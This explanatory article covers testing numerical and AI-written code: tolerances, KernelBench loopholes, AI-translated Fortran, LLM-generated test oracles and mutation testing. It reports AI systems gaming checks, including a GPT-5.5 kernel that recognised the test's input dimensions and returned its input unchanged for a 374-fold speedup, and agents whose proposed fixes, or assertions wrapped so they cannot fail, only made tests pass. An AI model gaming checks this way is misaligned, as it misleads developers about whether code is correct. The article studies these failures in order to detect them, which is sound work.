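The threshold for "too many" affects both false alarms and missed faults. Suppose the tester checks 100 independent averages, and each has a 1% chance of falling outside its accepted range even when the new version is correct. Rejecting the new version for a single out-of-range average would reject a correct version 63% of the time. Requiring at least five reduces this to about 0.3%, but may miss a fault that affects only four averages.

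Real averages are not independent. For example, a warmer atmosphere also holds more moisture. The test for the Community Earth System Model, a widely used American climate model, therefore first combines the averages into uncorrelated quantities.

A pass means the new version's climate resembles the old one's. The test may miss a fault whose effect is smaller than natural variation or limited to rare events.

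### Choosing a tolerance

Comparisons of numerical results usually allow for rounding. A common rule accepts an output x in place of the reference value y if

|x − y| ≤ a + r·|y|.

The absolute tolerance a is a fixed amount, and the relative tolerance r is a share of the reference value. If both are 0.01 and the right answer is 100, the rule accepts anything from 98.99 to 101.01. If the right answer is 0.0000025, the rule accepts both 0 and 0.009, which is 3,600 times the right answer.

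A tester can derive a tolerance from the arithmetic. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) uses a tolerance of about 4ε√N times the scale of the values when a program adds N numbers, where ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger floating-point number. The tolerance grows with √N rather than N because rounding errors partly cancel. For a million single-precision numbers with a scale of 1, it is about 0.0005.

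Another way to set an error limit is to measure the errors of programs known to be correct and set the limit slightly above them. Shah and Shrestha describe how Dipankar Sarkar did this for GPU kernels, small programs that perform one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. The tighter limits raised the share of faulty cases detected from 73.2% to 82.4%. They also caused 20 false alarms in 1,882 correct cases, up from none.

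Whether the tighter limits are worth using depends on how common faults are. If 100 of 1,000 results are wrong, the tighter limits find about nine more of them but add about ten false alarms. If only 10 are wrong, they find about one more and still add about ten false alarms.

### AI-written GPU kernels

Language models now write many GPU kernels, because faster kernels make AI systems cheaper to run. The standard benchmark, *KernelBench* (2025), has 250 problems. It compares each generated kernel with a reference written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on five sets of random inputs. In an experiment with 100 generated kernels, using 100 sets of inputs instead of five changed no verdicts. But all the inputs came from the same distribution, so the experiment could not reveal faults that appear only on other kinds of input.

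Later audits found several ways for a wrong kernel to pass:

| Weakness of the check | Wrong kernel that passes | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| The tolerance is larger than the right answers | One that returns only zeros | Measure the error relative to the right answer |
| Every input is between 0 and 1 | One that should replace negative numbers with 0 but returns its input unchanged | Also test negative, very large and very small inputs |
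| All inputs have the same dimensions | One that mishandles the end of a row unless the row fills a whole block | Include awkward lengths, such as 3 or 1,025 |
| The kernel receives memory that still holds the reference output | One that computes only part of the answer | Run the kernel before the reference |

In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found that an output of all zeros passes on 4 of 60 KernelBench problems at one common level of precision. One of these is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The benchmark's rows have 393,216 entries, so a typical share is about 0.0000025, and zero is well within the absolute tolerance of 0.01.

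A generated kernel applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows, but it still passed testing. It ran 1.74 times as fast as the PyTorch version, and Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days. Adding up a single row would have exposed the error, because each row summed to 384 instead of 1.

GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the kernel that returns its input unchanged. The kernel first checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test, and it scored a 374-fold speedup. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added hidden tests that multiply the standard inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. Across seven models, these tests revealed such shortcuts on 11.6% of problems. *KernelBenchX* (2026) instead multiplies about one in every thousand input values by 50.

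The memory fault in the last row of the table was in KernelBench itself. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, reports that the benchmark ran the reference first and then let the kernel reuse the memory that held the reference's output. Any part of the output that the kernel failed to compute therefore already contained the right answer.

Researchers disagree about whether a kernel should work for inputs of other dimensions. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) treats a failure on them as a fault. One of Sarkar's softmax kernels passed all 10 tests with regular dimensions and failed 6 of 10 with awkward ones. Because he planted the faults himself, his results show what the standard check can miss but don't measure how often models make such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues keep the dimensions fixed because programmers often write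 kernels for one size to make them faster. A specialised kernel is safe if it reports an error for other sizes rather than returning wrong numbers.

In the largest audit, Shah and Shrestha tested 2,638 machine-generated kernels already accepted into a public collection. Of these, 39.5% failed at least one check that involves no tolerance, such as whether the kernel gives identical output every time. Under KernelBench's rule, 93.7% of the same kernels passed.

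Most of the failures came from a single test, which inserts infinities and NaNs into the input. A NaN ("not a number") is the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0. A correct kernel usually passes a NaN on, so the user can see that something went wrong earlier, but many of these kernels replaced it with an ordinary number. Their developers may never have intended them to handle such inputs. Without that test, the share of kernels that failed a check with no tolerance falls to 8.7%, a more cautious estimate. Shah and Shrestha also examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be clearly broken, 8 to depend on the tolerance, and 7 to be outside the scope of the audit.

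Stricter checks can also reject correct kernels. Agarwal and colleagues measured errors of 140% in three correct kernels because the test gave the kernels and the reference different random weights. They recommend first running a kernel known to be correct through the whole test. This check caught four of their ten measurement mistakes.

### AI-translated scientific programs

Much scientific software is written in Fortran, and several research groups have used AI to translate it into newer languages. The original program then serves as the reference implementation.

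Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ForTress*, give a small example. Fortran's `ANINT` function rounds to the nearest whole number and rounds halves away from zero. A language model translated it as `np.round`, from Python's numerical library NumPy, which rounds halves to the nearest even number. Another translation was `floor(x + 0.5)`, which adds a half and rounds down:

| x | `ANINT` | `np.round` | `floor(x + 0.5)` |
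|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| −2.5 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.49999999999999994 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Random testing would probably miss the rounding difference, because a random number with many decimal places is almost never exactly halfway between two whole numbers. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for simulating materials, this difference changed three components of a result from −4 to 4. Dai and colleagues tested two versions of the language model Claude on 50 pieces of code that use this kind of rounding. The older version mistranslated 46.5 of them on average, and the newer one 34.5.

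Their system, ForTress, stores each corrected translation as a fixed rule and uses Lean to prove some of the rules correct. It translated about 106,000 lines of Fortran, and the output matched the original bit for bit on every benchmark test. The proof for the corrected rounding rule covers exact real numbers, not floating-point ones. Such a proof can miss floating-point errors, because code such as `int(math.sqrt(n))` is correct for exact real numbers but can give the wrong answer in floating point.

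A translation of a whole simulation is harder to compare. Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026), in *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, used an AI coding agent to translate 74,000 lines of the ocean model FESOM2, first into C and then into a form of C++ that also runs on graphics processors. They accepted the C version because its statistics matched the original over five simulated years. Sea-surface temperatures, for example, typically differed by 0.006 °C. They set a stricter standard for the C++ version, which matched the C version bit for bit over a simulated year on an ordinary processor.

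An earlier attempt failed because small "improvements" to the code accumulated. In one case, a simpler formula replaced a lookup table and gave values of the wrong size. Each of these changes produced plausible output and took a long time to find. Koldunov and colleagues therefore required a line-by-line translation, so that any difference in behaviour from the Fortran counted as a fault. After the agent copied a wrong value from a comment, they also made it quote the line of code that sets each constant.

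Testing modules separately can miss errors in how they fit together. Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026), in *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*, translated a 19,000-line Fortran model of vegetation and land surfaces. They compared individual modules with the original using a relative tolerance of 0.0001, but still found mismatched array sizes and indexing conventions when they joined the modules. The complete model then agreed with the original over a 31-day simulation of a single walnut orchard, which leaves other climates and seasons untested.

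The choice of error measure can also hide a fault. Linck, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX*, report that translations of a small rainfall program by four language models matched the original almost to the limits of floating-point precision. They measured the mean absolute error across all outputs. If one output in a million were wrong by 1, and the rest were exact, the mean error would be 0.000001, so a tester should also check the largest error. The translations also match the original partly because the system repairs those that fail the comparison.

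Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, considers translations and reimplementations well suited to AI agents because the success criteria are clear. A scientist who asks an AI for a new solver has no original to compare it with, but can still test it using manufactured solutions, conservation laws and limiting cases, because these can be derived from the equations.

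## Having language models write the checks

A language model can write tests, properties and metamorphic relations in seconds, which removes much of the work that has kept developers from using them. The usefulness of these checks depends mainly on whether the model bases them on what the code does or on what the documentation implies it should do.

Suppose a model runs the faulty `integer_sqrt` function on 9999999999999999 and copies the result into a test:

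```python
assert integer_sqrt(9999999999999999) == 100000000
```

This test passes, although the right answer is 99999999. If someone later corrects the function, the test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake. A model that starts from the definition, "the largest whole number whose square does not exceed n", can instead write a test that checks whether the output r satisfies r² ≤ n < (r + 1)², which the faulty output does not.

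### Why checks based on code preserve its faults

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) examined whether language models describe a program's actual or intended behaviour, using four models and code from 24 Java projects. In one task, a model was given a function and an assertion, either or both of which could be wrong, and had to judge whether the assertion was right. A model judging by intended behaviour would accept a correct assertion even if the function was faulty. The models mostly judged by what the code did, and their accuracy was below 50% in some cases.

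The models performed up to 15.4% better when the tests used names chosen by developers instead of names produced by a tool. A name such as `century_is_not_leap_year` describes part of the intended behavior, which a model can't learn from a name such as `test07`.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, cite a follow-up study in which generating tests from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%. They then measured what such tests do to a project over time. They took 145 past pull requests from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model wrote tests after seeing the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. Charoosaei and colleagues ran each test on the faulty and the original code, which gives four possible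 results. For the square root function, they would look like this:

| Test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The root of 9999999999999999 is 99999999 | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| The root of 9999999999999999 is 100000000 | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| The root of 16 is 4 | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| The root of 16 is 5 | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

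Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests enforced the planted fault and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Test generators usually repair or discard any test that fails on the current code, so when that code is faulty, they remove every test that reveals the fault. The researchers could count such tests only because they kept some that an ordinary tool would have discarded.

After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. When the researchers combined faults from many pull requests in one codebase, the projects' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of the faults. A developer who fixes a fault that a test enforces will see that test fail and have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

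The researchers selected artificial faults that existing tests had missed, so the percentages may differ for ordinary mistakes. Tests based on code can still detect unintended changes to behaviour that someone has already verified, but they are not evidence that new code is right.

### Where a check gets its authority

The text of a check doesn't reveal where it came from. An assertion that overtime pays 1.5 times the normal rate may come from the pay agreement, from the program itself, or from what a model learned about payroll in training. Mughal and Bilal therefore classify checks by what someone would point to when defending the verdict. They found seven such sources and counted the main one in each of 83 studies:

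| Source of authority | Studies | What a payroll tester would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the intended behaviour | 35 | The pay agreement |
| Current code or its existing tests | 17 | What the program pays now |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | What the model says is normal |
| A person's criteria | 7 | The payroll manager's decision |
| Another implementation | 5 | A second payroll program |
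| An earlier version | 2 | Last month's release |
| Signs of a breakdown | 0 | A crash |

In 65 of the studies, the model wrote a check that another mechanism applied, such as an assertion run as code. In 16, the model judged the output itself. Running an assertion gives more repeatable results than asking a model, but it doesn't make the assertion more likely to be right.

Mughal and Bilal rank the sources by how well a tester can defend them, not by measured error rates. They acknowledge that a well-tested second implementation may be more reliable than a defective specification. Their question is still useful to a reviewer, who has nothing to verify a check against if its only sources are the code and the model.

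Many tools give the model more than one source of information. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 approaches that generate assertions. Of these, 75% give the model the program, 30% a specification and 20% the documentation.

### Keeping the code out of the prompt

One way to avoid copying the code's faults into the tests is to hide the code from the model when it decides what the output should be. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) takes this approach. A model first generates tests, from which the researchers keep only the inputs. The model then reads the task description and writes the expected result for each input without seeing the faulty program.

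Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried a similar approach on ten real Java bugs with five models. The generated checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. But Ma wrote each requirement by comparing the faulty code with its correction, so each one described exactly the behaviour the bug had broken. Ordinary requirements rarely describe the affected behaviour so precisely, and Ma calls the findings preliminary.

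Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, seem to have found the opposite. They took tests that exposed 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions, and asked two models to write new ones. The models did better when they saw the whole class (a unit of related functions and data), even though the class contained the bug. The compilation rates suggest a reason:

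| What the model saw | Assertions that compiled | Assertions that failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test without its assertions | 49% | 41% | 83% |
| The test and the function | 59% | 40% | 68% |
| The test and the whole class | 76% | 54% | 70% |

Most of the improvement came from producing code that compiled. Among the assertions that compiled, a smaller share were right when the model had seen the faulty code. Part of that decline may be because the bugs for which a model can write an assertion that compiles without seeing the code are probably easier. Still, it makes sense to give the model the names, data types and documentation it needs to write a working test, and to withhold the function bodies.

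### From prose to properties and relations

Researchers have tested whether models can turn documentation into general rules. In 2023, Vikram and colleagues asked models to write Hypothesis tests for 40 functions from 10 Python libraries. According to *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, only 41% of the tests from their best setup ran without errors and passed on the existing code, and the tests covered at most 21% of the documented properties. In 2024, Endres and colleagues studied how well models translate prose into postconditions, or conditions that must hold when a function finishes. For example, "returns the employee's remaining leave" might become the condition that the result equals the allowance minus the days booked.

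Models can also propose metamorphic relations. In a survey of 93 studies, Zheng and colleagues describe systems that derive relations from requirements, documentation or source code, and others that write code to construct follow-up inputs. Assertions are still more common. Of the studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 56 used assertions and 12 used metamorphic relations.

A generated relation has to be valid, meaning that every correct program satisfies it, and useful, meaning that programs with likely faults violate it. For example, the relation between the integer square roots of n and 4n is valid, but it never exposes the rounding fault. A model could propose ten valid relations like this and still miss the fault, so the share of relations that are valid is a poor measure of how many faults they will find.

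### An agent that tested 100 Python packages

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* replaced the single request to a model with an agent that could read files, run tests and revise its work. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.1, and followed six steps:

1. Determine whether the target is a file, a module or a single function.
2. Read its code and documentation, and look at how other code uses it.
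3. Propose properties that this evidence supports.
4. Write them as Hypothesis tests.
5. Run the tests. If one fails, check whether the failure is repeatable, the input realistic and the property something the code claims, and revise the test if it is a false alarm. If one passes, check that it tests something worthwhile.
6. Report any remaining bug with a failing input, a short script that reproduces it and, if possible, a fix.

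The researchers ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 packages, 30 of which they had chosen by hand and 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. It produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50. They then wrote a scoring guide, had the model grade all the reports with it, and reviewed the 21 that got full marks:

| Reports reviewed | Valid bugs | Valid and worth reporting |
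|---|---|---|
| Sample of 50 | 56% (95% interval 42% to 70%) | 32% (19% to 45%) |
| 21 ranked highest | 86% | 81% |

Even experts found the reports hard to judge. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31 before the two reviewers discussed their differences. If each had called 56% of the reports valid, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 33 of the 50. Neither reviewer maintained all the packages, so their final verdicts are also less certain than the percentages suggest.

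The ranking is useful to a developer with little time. But the evidence for it is that reviewers judged 18 of the 21 top-scoring reports valid, and they knew that these reports had top scores. If 45% of all 984 reports were valid, a developer who read only those 21 would also miss most of the more than 400 valid ones.

Running the agent cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. If 56% of reports are valid, as in the sample of 50, that is about $10 per valid bug. The sample came from the 80% of reports with the highest initial scores, so the true share may be lower. If none of the bottom 20% were valid, the share would be 45% and the cost about $12. Neither cost includes people's time. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a stricter process that they adopted before reporting more bugs. Three experts examine each bug,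 at an average of an hour per bug, and the researchers then check it again. At that rate, review costs far more than running the model.

The researchers reported five bugs to the packages' developers, who accepted fixes for three. One was in a function meant to split a dictionary (a table of names and values) into chunks. Given five entries and a chunk size of two, it returned the first two entries three times. The agent found this by checking whether the chunks combined to form the original dictionary.

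### A real fault and a false alarm

Another of the three was in NumPy's `numpy.random.wald`, which draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing* shows how the agent tested it in a later run. The agent read the documentation and existing tests, and noted that the function's mean and scale must both be positive. The Wald distribution produces only positive numbers, so the agent wrote a test that called the function with random settings and checked that every result was positive. The test failed because some results were zero. In the earlier run for the study, the function had returned negative numbers when the mean was 100 million.

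The cause was catastrophic cancellation, in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves little except rounding error. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. NumPy's developers confirmed the fault, and version 2.3.4 includes a more accurate formula.

The agent's fixes were wrong. In the first run it suggested replacing negative results with zero, and in the second, replacing results that were too small with a tiny positive number. Either change would have made the agent's test pass while leaving the inaccurate calculation in place. The property exposed the fault, but satisfying it doesn't show that a repair is correct, since a function that always returned 1 would also satisfy it.

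The agent used similar reasoning on python-dateutil's `easter` function, but this time it raised a false alarm. Easter always falls on a Sunday, so the agent tested whether the function always returns a Sunday. For the year 2480 and the Julian calendar, the function returned 19 April, which Python identified as a Friday.

According to a post by the Hypothesis project, the agent had confused two calendars. The function calculates Easter in the calendar the user selects but returns it as a Python date, which Python treats as Gregorian. In 2480 the Julian calendar will be 16 days behind the Gregorian, so Julian 19 April is Gregorian 5 May, a Sunday. The package's developers said the behaviour was intended but agreed it was confusing.

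In both cases, the agent tested a well-known fact about a familiar concept. Both facts were true, but only the first applied to the value the function returned. A reviewer who knew about Easter but not about how this function handles dates could easily have accepted the second report.

### Finding planted bugs in PBT-Bench

A study of real packages can't show how many bugs an agent missed, because nobody knows how many the packages contain. PBT-Bench, by Jing and colleagues, has 100 problems with a total of 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. Each bug breaks a rule in the library's documentation, but the library's existing tests still pass. An agent finds a bug if it writes a test that fails with the bug present and passes when only that bug is removed.

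Jing and colleagues tested eight models, and later added Claude Opus 4.8. Each model worked under two prompts. The open-ended one asked for a failing test and didn't mention properties. The other told the model to use Hypothesis, described common kinds of property, and asked for at least five tests based on the documentation. The table shows the share of bugs that some of the models found:

| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property-testing prompt |
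|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Sonnet 4.6 scored highest under the property-testing prompt and Grok 4.1 Fast lowest. Opus 4.8 gained the most from that prompt, because under the open-ended one it usually stopped after finding a single bug. Opus did almost as well (80.8%) with a shorter prompt that told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation but didn't describe any kinds of property. Qwen and DeepSeek benefited more from those descriptions. Developers should therefore ask explicitly for tests of every documented rule, even when using a strong model.

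The models also failed in different ways under the two prompts. In a sample of failures under the open-ended prompt, 59% came from wrong expected values and 32% from tests that tried only a few hand-picked inputs. Under the property-testing prompt, the rule was more often right but the inputs were unsuitable. In 31% of the sampled failures, the test discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% the generator's range did not include them. For example, a payroll test that discards employees who work more than 40 hours would miss every fault in the overtime calculation.

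Bugs that involve several calls or related runs, including those that need metamorphic tests, were the hardest to find. The eight original models found 51% of them on average, compared with 66% of the simplest bugs.

Together, the eight models and two prompts found 99.5% of the bugs, or all but two. A bug counts as found only if the same model with the same prompt found it in at least two of three runs. Sonnet 4.6 found 86.8% with the property-testing prompt, and adding its tests from the open-ended prompt raised this to 95.1%, so using a second prompt with the same model is an easy way to find more bugs. Reaching 99.5% is harder in practice, because a developer would have to run all 16 combinations and investigate all their false alarms.

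The benchmark includes only bugs that a property can expose, which favours the method. But Jing and colleagues removed or redesigned problems that both Sonnet 4.6 and another model had solved completely, so its bugs are harder than an unfiltered set would be.

### Precision and recall

The study of Python packages measured precision, the share of reported bugs that are real. PBT-Bench measures recall, the share of real bugs that the agent finds:

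precision = valid reports / all reports

recall = bugs found / all bugs.

An agent can have high precision, meaning that most of the bugs it reports are real, but low recall, meaning that it finds few of the bugs that exist. If a program has 100 bugs and an agent reports ten, nine of them real, its precision is 90% but its recall is 9%. PBT-Bench's main score doesn't penalize false alarms. A wrong test that fails on both versions of the code earns no credit, but it doesn't lower the score.

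Precision tells a developer how seriously to take a bug report. Someone who has to accept or reject code also needs to know what it means when the agent reports nothing, and that depends on recall. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program contains a certain kind of fault, and the agent never raises false alarms. If its recall is 83%, the chance that the program is faulty despite a clean result is

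(0.5 × 0.17) / (0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5) ≈ 15%.

If its recall is 42%, the chance is 37%. Recall on planted bugs is only a rough guide here, since real faults may break rules that nobody wrote down. The planted bugs also leave out the difficulty in the Easter case, because each one breaks a documented rule and the developers' intent is not in dispute.

### When one model writes both the code and the tests

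If a model misreads a request while writing code, it may misread it again while writing the tests. Suppose it misreads "the three highest scores" with probability p, and writes the code and the test separately, without seeing one while writing the other. Suppose too that the test distinguishes the two readings. The code passes if both follow the right reading or both follow the wrong one, so the share of passing programs that are wrong is

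p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

| Chance of misreading, p | Passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 60% | 69% |

When a specification can be read in two ways, a model that writes a test without seeing the code has some probability p of choosing the wrong reading. Passing the test is evidence that the program is right if p is below 50%, but if p is above 50%, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than an untested one. If the model writes the test after reading its own code, the test will probably follow the same reading as the code, right or wrong, so passing is almost no evidence either way.

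Many coding agents rewrite the code until the tests pass. The final program then matches the interpretation of the request used in the test, so it is wrong with probability p, the same as without any test. A failed test is much more useful if the agent shows the conflict to the user. If the user always resolves it correctly, the program is wrong only when the code and the test are both based on a misreading of the request. This happens with probability p², which is 1% when p is 10%.

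*Agentic Property-Based Testing* describes a 2025 system by He, Chen and colleagues in which one model writes the code and another writes properties from the problem description. Failures guide the next version of the code. The system produced better code than a similar method based on examples. One likely advantage is that the second model doesn't have to calculate the right outputs. But both models read the same description, so they can still misread it in the same way.

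Smaller models have difficulty calculating expected outputs. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters to write test inputs and expected outputs for programming-contest problems. On a set of 114 problems, they kept the inputs on which three accepted solutions agreed. On those inputs, the smaller model's expected output matched the solutions' output 28% of the time, and the larger model's matched 50% of the time.

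A common alternative is to run one accepted solution and treat its output as the right answer. This fails if the input is invalid. Suppose a problem limits n to values from 1 to 100, and a test uses n = 0. The accepted solution might return 0 while another program crashes. The crash then looks like a fault in the second program, although it was never required to handle n = 0.

Liang and colleagues measured how much this distorts results. They mutated the models' test inputs and kept the mutated inputs that detected the most faulty programs. With one accepted solution as the reference, the mutations raised the share of faulty programs detected by about 12 percentage points on the 114 problems. When they ran two more accepted solutions and removed every test on which the three disagreed, the gain fell to about 2 points. Two reviewers examined 300 disputed inputs from this and an earlier set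 of problems. They estimated that 94% of such inputs were invalid but about 4% were valid, so a disagreement still needs investigation.

The researchers also tested whether models learn from being told which faults each input had detected. As a control, they gave the models the same feedback with the faults shuffled among the inputs. On the 114 problems, real feedback did 0.13 points better than shuffled feedback with one model and 0.5 points worse with the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. An improvement over several rounds therefore doesn't show that the model has understood its failures.

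The experiment used small models, and no single model wrote both the code and the tests, so it doesn't measure how often that setup fails. But it shows how repeated selection can favor tests that exploit a flawed check. Liang and colleagues recommend finalizing the set of tests first, then checking it against at least two independent programs that weren't used in the selection.

### Reviewing generated checks

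A reviewer can examine generated checks without having to trust the model that wrote them:

1. Ask for the sentence of intent behind each check, and confirm that the sentence exists and supports the check.
2. Look for checks that cannot fail.
3. Run each check on code that is deliberately broken, and on outputs known to be right.
4. When a check fails, decide whether it matches the intent before letting the model change either the check or the code.

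For the payroll program, the first step might look like this:

| Generated check | Sentence of intent | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The 41st hour in a week pays 1.5 times the normal rate | Pay agreement: "Hours above 40 are paid at time and a half" | Keep it |
| Employee 1042 earns 2,318.40 in March | None, because the model copied the program's output | Work out the amount by hand or label the check as a record of current behaviour |
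| Net pay is never negative | None, because the model assumed it | Ask whether the company can recover an earlier overpayment |
| An employee who leaves receives pay for unused leave | Staff handbook, but it excludes temporary workers | Correct the condition |

The second step is needed because a check can look thorough and still accept everything. This test seems to compare the amounts on a payslip:

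```python
def test_amounts_add_up(payslip):
    try:
        assert payslip.deductions + payslip.net == payslip.gross
    except Exception:
        pass
```

In Python, a failed assertion raises an exception. The last two lines catch it and do nothing, so the test passes whatever the amounts are. The test printed in the Easter report has the same flaw, so it could not have failed, although the report lists 2480 as a failing input. Maaz and colleagues describe another run in which the agent noticed that it had wrapped a passing test this way. When it removed the wrapping, the test failed and revealed a bug.

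Less obvious versions include a test that uses the same function to compute both the actual and the expected result, and a generator that leaves out the difficult inputs. The Hypothesis project reports that models often limit the length of a list for no reason, and that telling them not to has only partly solved the problem.

For the third step, the reviewer might change the overtime rate from 1.5 to 1.4 and confirm that at least one check fails. Mutation testing automates this by introducing many small faults. The checks also need to pass on correct outputs, because a check that always fails would detect every planted fault.

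One of the agent's five reported bugs shows why both are necessary. The function `item_hash` should turn a piece of data into a short code, but a mistake made it return the same code for every list. The agent found this real bug by testing the property that different lists always get different codes. Its proposed fix sorts the items first, as the original code was apparently meant to do, so [1, 2] and [2, 1] would still get the same code and the repaired function would also fail the test.

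## Measuring the strength of a test suite

A reviewer can read a few generated checks and spot one that cannot fail, but a program's full test suite may contain thousands. When they all pass, the code may be right, the tests may be too weak to expose its faults, or some tests may not have run. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate, which decides automatically whether software may ship, that passed on the basis of checks it had never run.

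Developers usually measure a suite by how much code it runs or how many artificial faults it detects. They can also calculate how high a program's failure rate could still be after a long run without failures.

### Code coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions, such as the true and false outcomes of an `if`. This test reaches 100% on both:

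```python
def weekly_pay(hours, rate):
    if hours > 40:
        return 40 * rate + (hours - 40) * rate * 1.5
    return hours * rate

def test_weekly_pay():
    weekly_pay(38, 20)
    weekly_pay(45, 20)
```

The two calls run every line, but the test never checks the results, so it fails only if the function crashes. It would still pass if the function calculated overtime at 0.15 times the normal rate or returned zero for everyone.

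Low coverage is informative because a test cannot expose a fault in code it never runs. It is less clear whether high coverage means anything. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs and counted how many artificial faults each suite detected. They measured the relationship between coverage and faults detected with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A τ of 0.8 means that in 90% of pairs of suites, the suite with higher coverage also detected more faults.

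For the date library Joda Time, the correlation τ between coverage and fault detection was between 0.80 and 0.85. But larger suites run more code and detect more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, τ fell to almost zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but should not be a target.

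Studies of real faults have also had mixed results. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in one large system and a strong one in another.

### Coverage of AI-written tests

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated this kind of study with about 101,000 tests written by 11 language models. Models that wrote tests with higher branch coverage also tended to write tests that detected more artificial faults, with a correlation of 0.82. Among suites by the same model, the correlations were mostly below 0.2. Coverage can therefore help a developer choose between models, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular suite is strong.

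Even the comparison between models depends on giving them correct code. Zhao and colleagues found coverage unreliable when the code might already contain the fault that the tests should expose, which is the situation of anyone reviewing new AI-written code.

A test with a wrong assertion can still add coverage, because the code under test runs before the assertion fails. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four language models wrote for complex Java functions. About a fifth did not run successfully, and 15.6% of those failures involved wrong assertions.

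The tests that did run concentrated on ordinary inputs. They covered negative numbers in only 23.8% of the cases where Shi and colleagues considered them relevant, and null inputs (no value at all) in 34.8%. Error-handling blocks scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well tests checked each part of a function. A reviewer of payroll code should therefore look for tests with missing hours, negative adjustments and failed database connections, whatever the total coverage.

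The number of assertions may be a better guide to a test suite's strength. Zhang and Mesbah found that it correlated strongly with test effectiveness in Java programs, according to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). A language model could easily inflate that number too, by adding assertions that check nothing important.

### Mutation testing

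Mutation testing measures whether tests notice changes in the code:

1. Confirm that all the tests pass on the original program.
2. Make many copies, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing `>` with `>=`.
3. Run the tests on each mutant. If any test fails, the suite has detected that mutant.
4. Exclude mutants that behave exactly like the original.
5. Divide the number of detected mutants by the number that remain.

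The payroll test above detects no wrong results, despite its full coverage. Suppose a developer adds assertions that the pay is 760 for 38 hours and 950 for 45. The suite now detects some changes:

| Change to the code | Pay for 38 hours | Pay for 45 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1.5` becomes `1.4` | 760 | 940 | Detected |
| The last line adds instead of multiplying | 58 | 950 | Detected |
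| `hours > 40` becomes `hours > 41` | 760 | 950 | Missed |
| `hours > 40` becomes `hours >= 40` | 760 | 950 | Cannot be detected |

A test with 41 hours would detect the third change, because the correct pay is 830 and the mutant returns 820. No test can detect the last change, because both formulas give the same pay for exactly 40 hours. Testers call such a copy an equivalent mutant.

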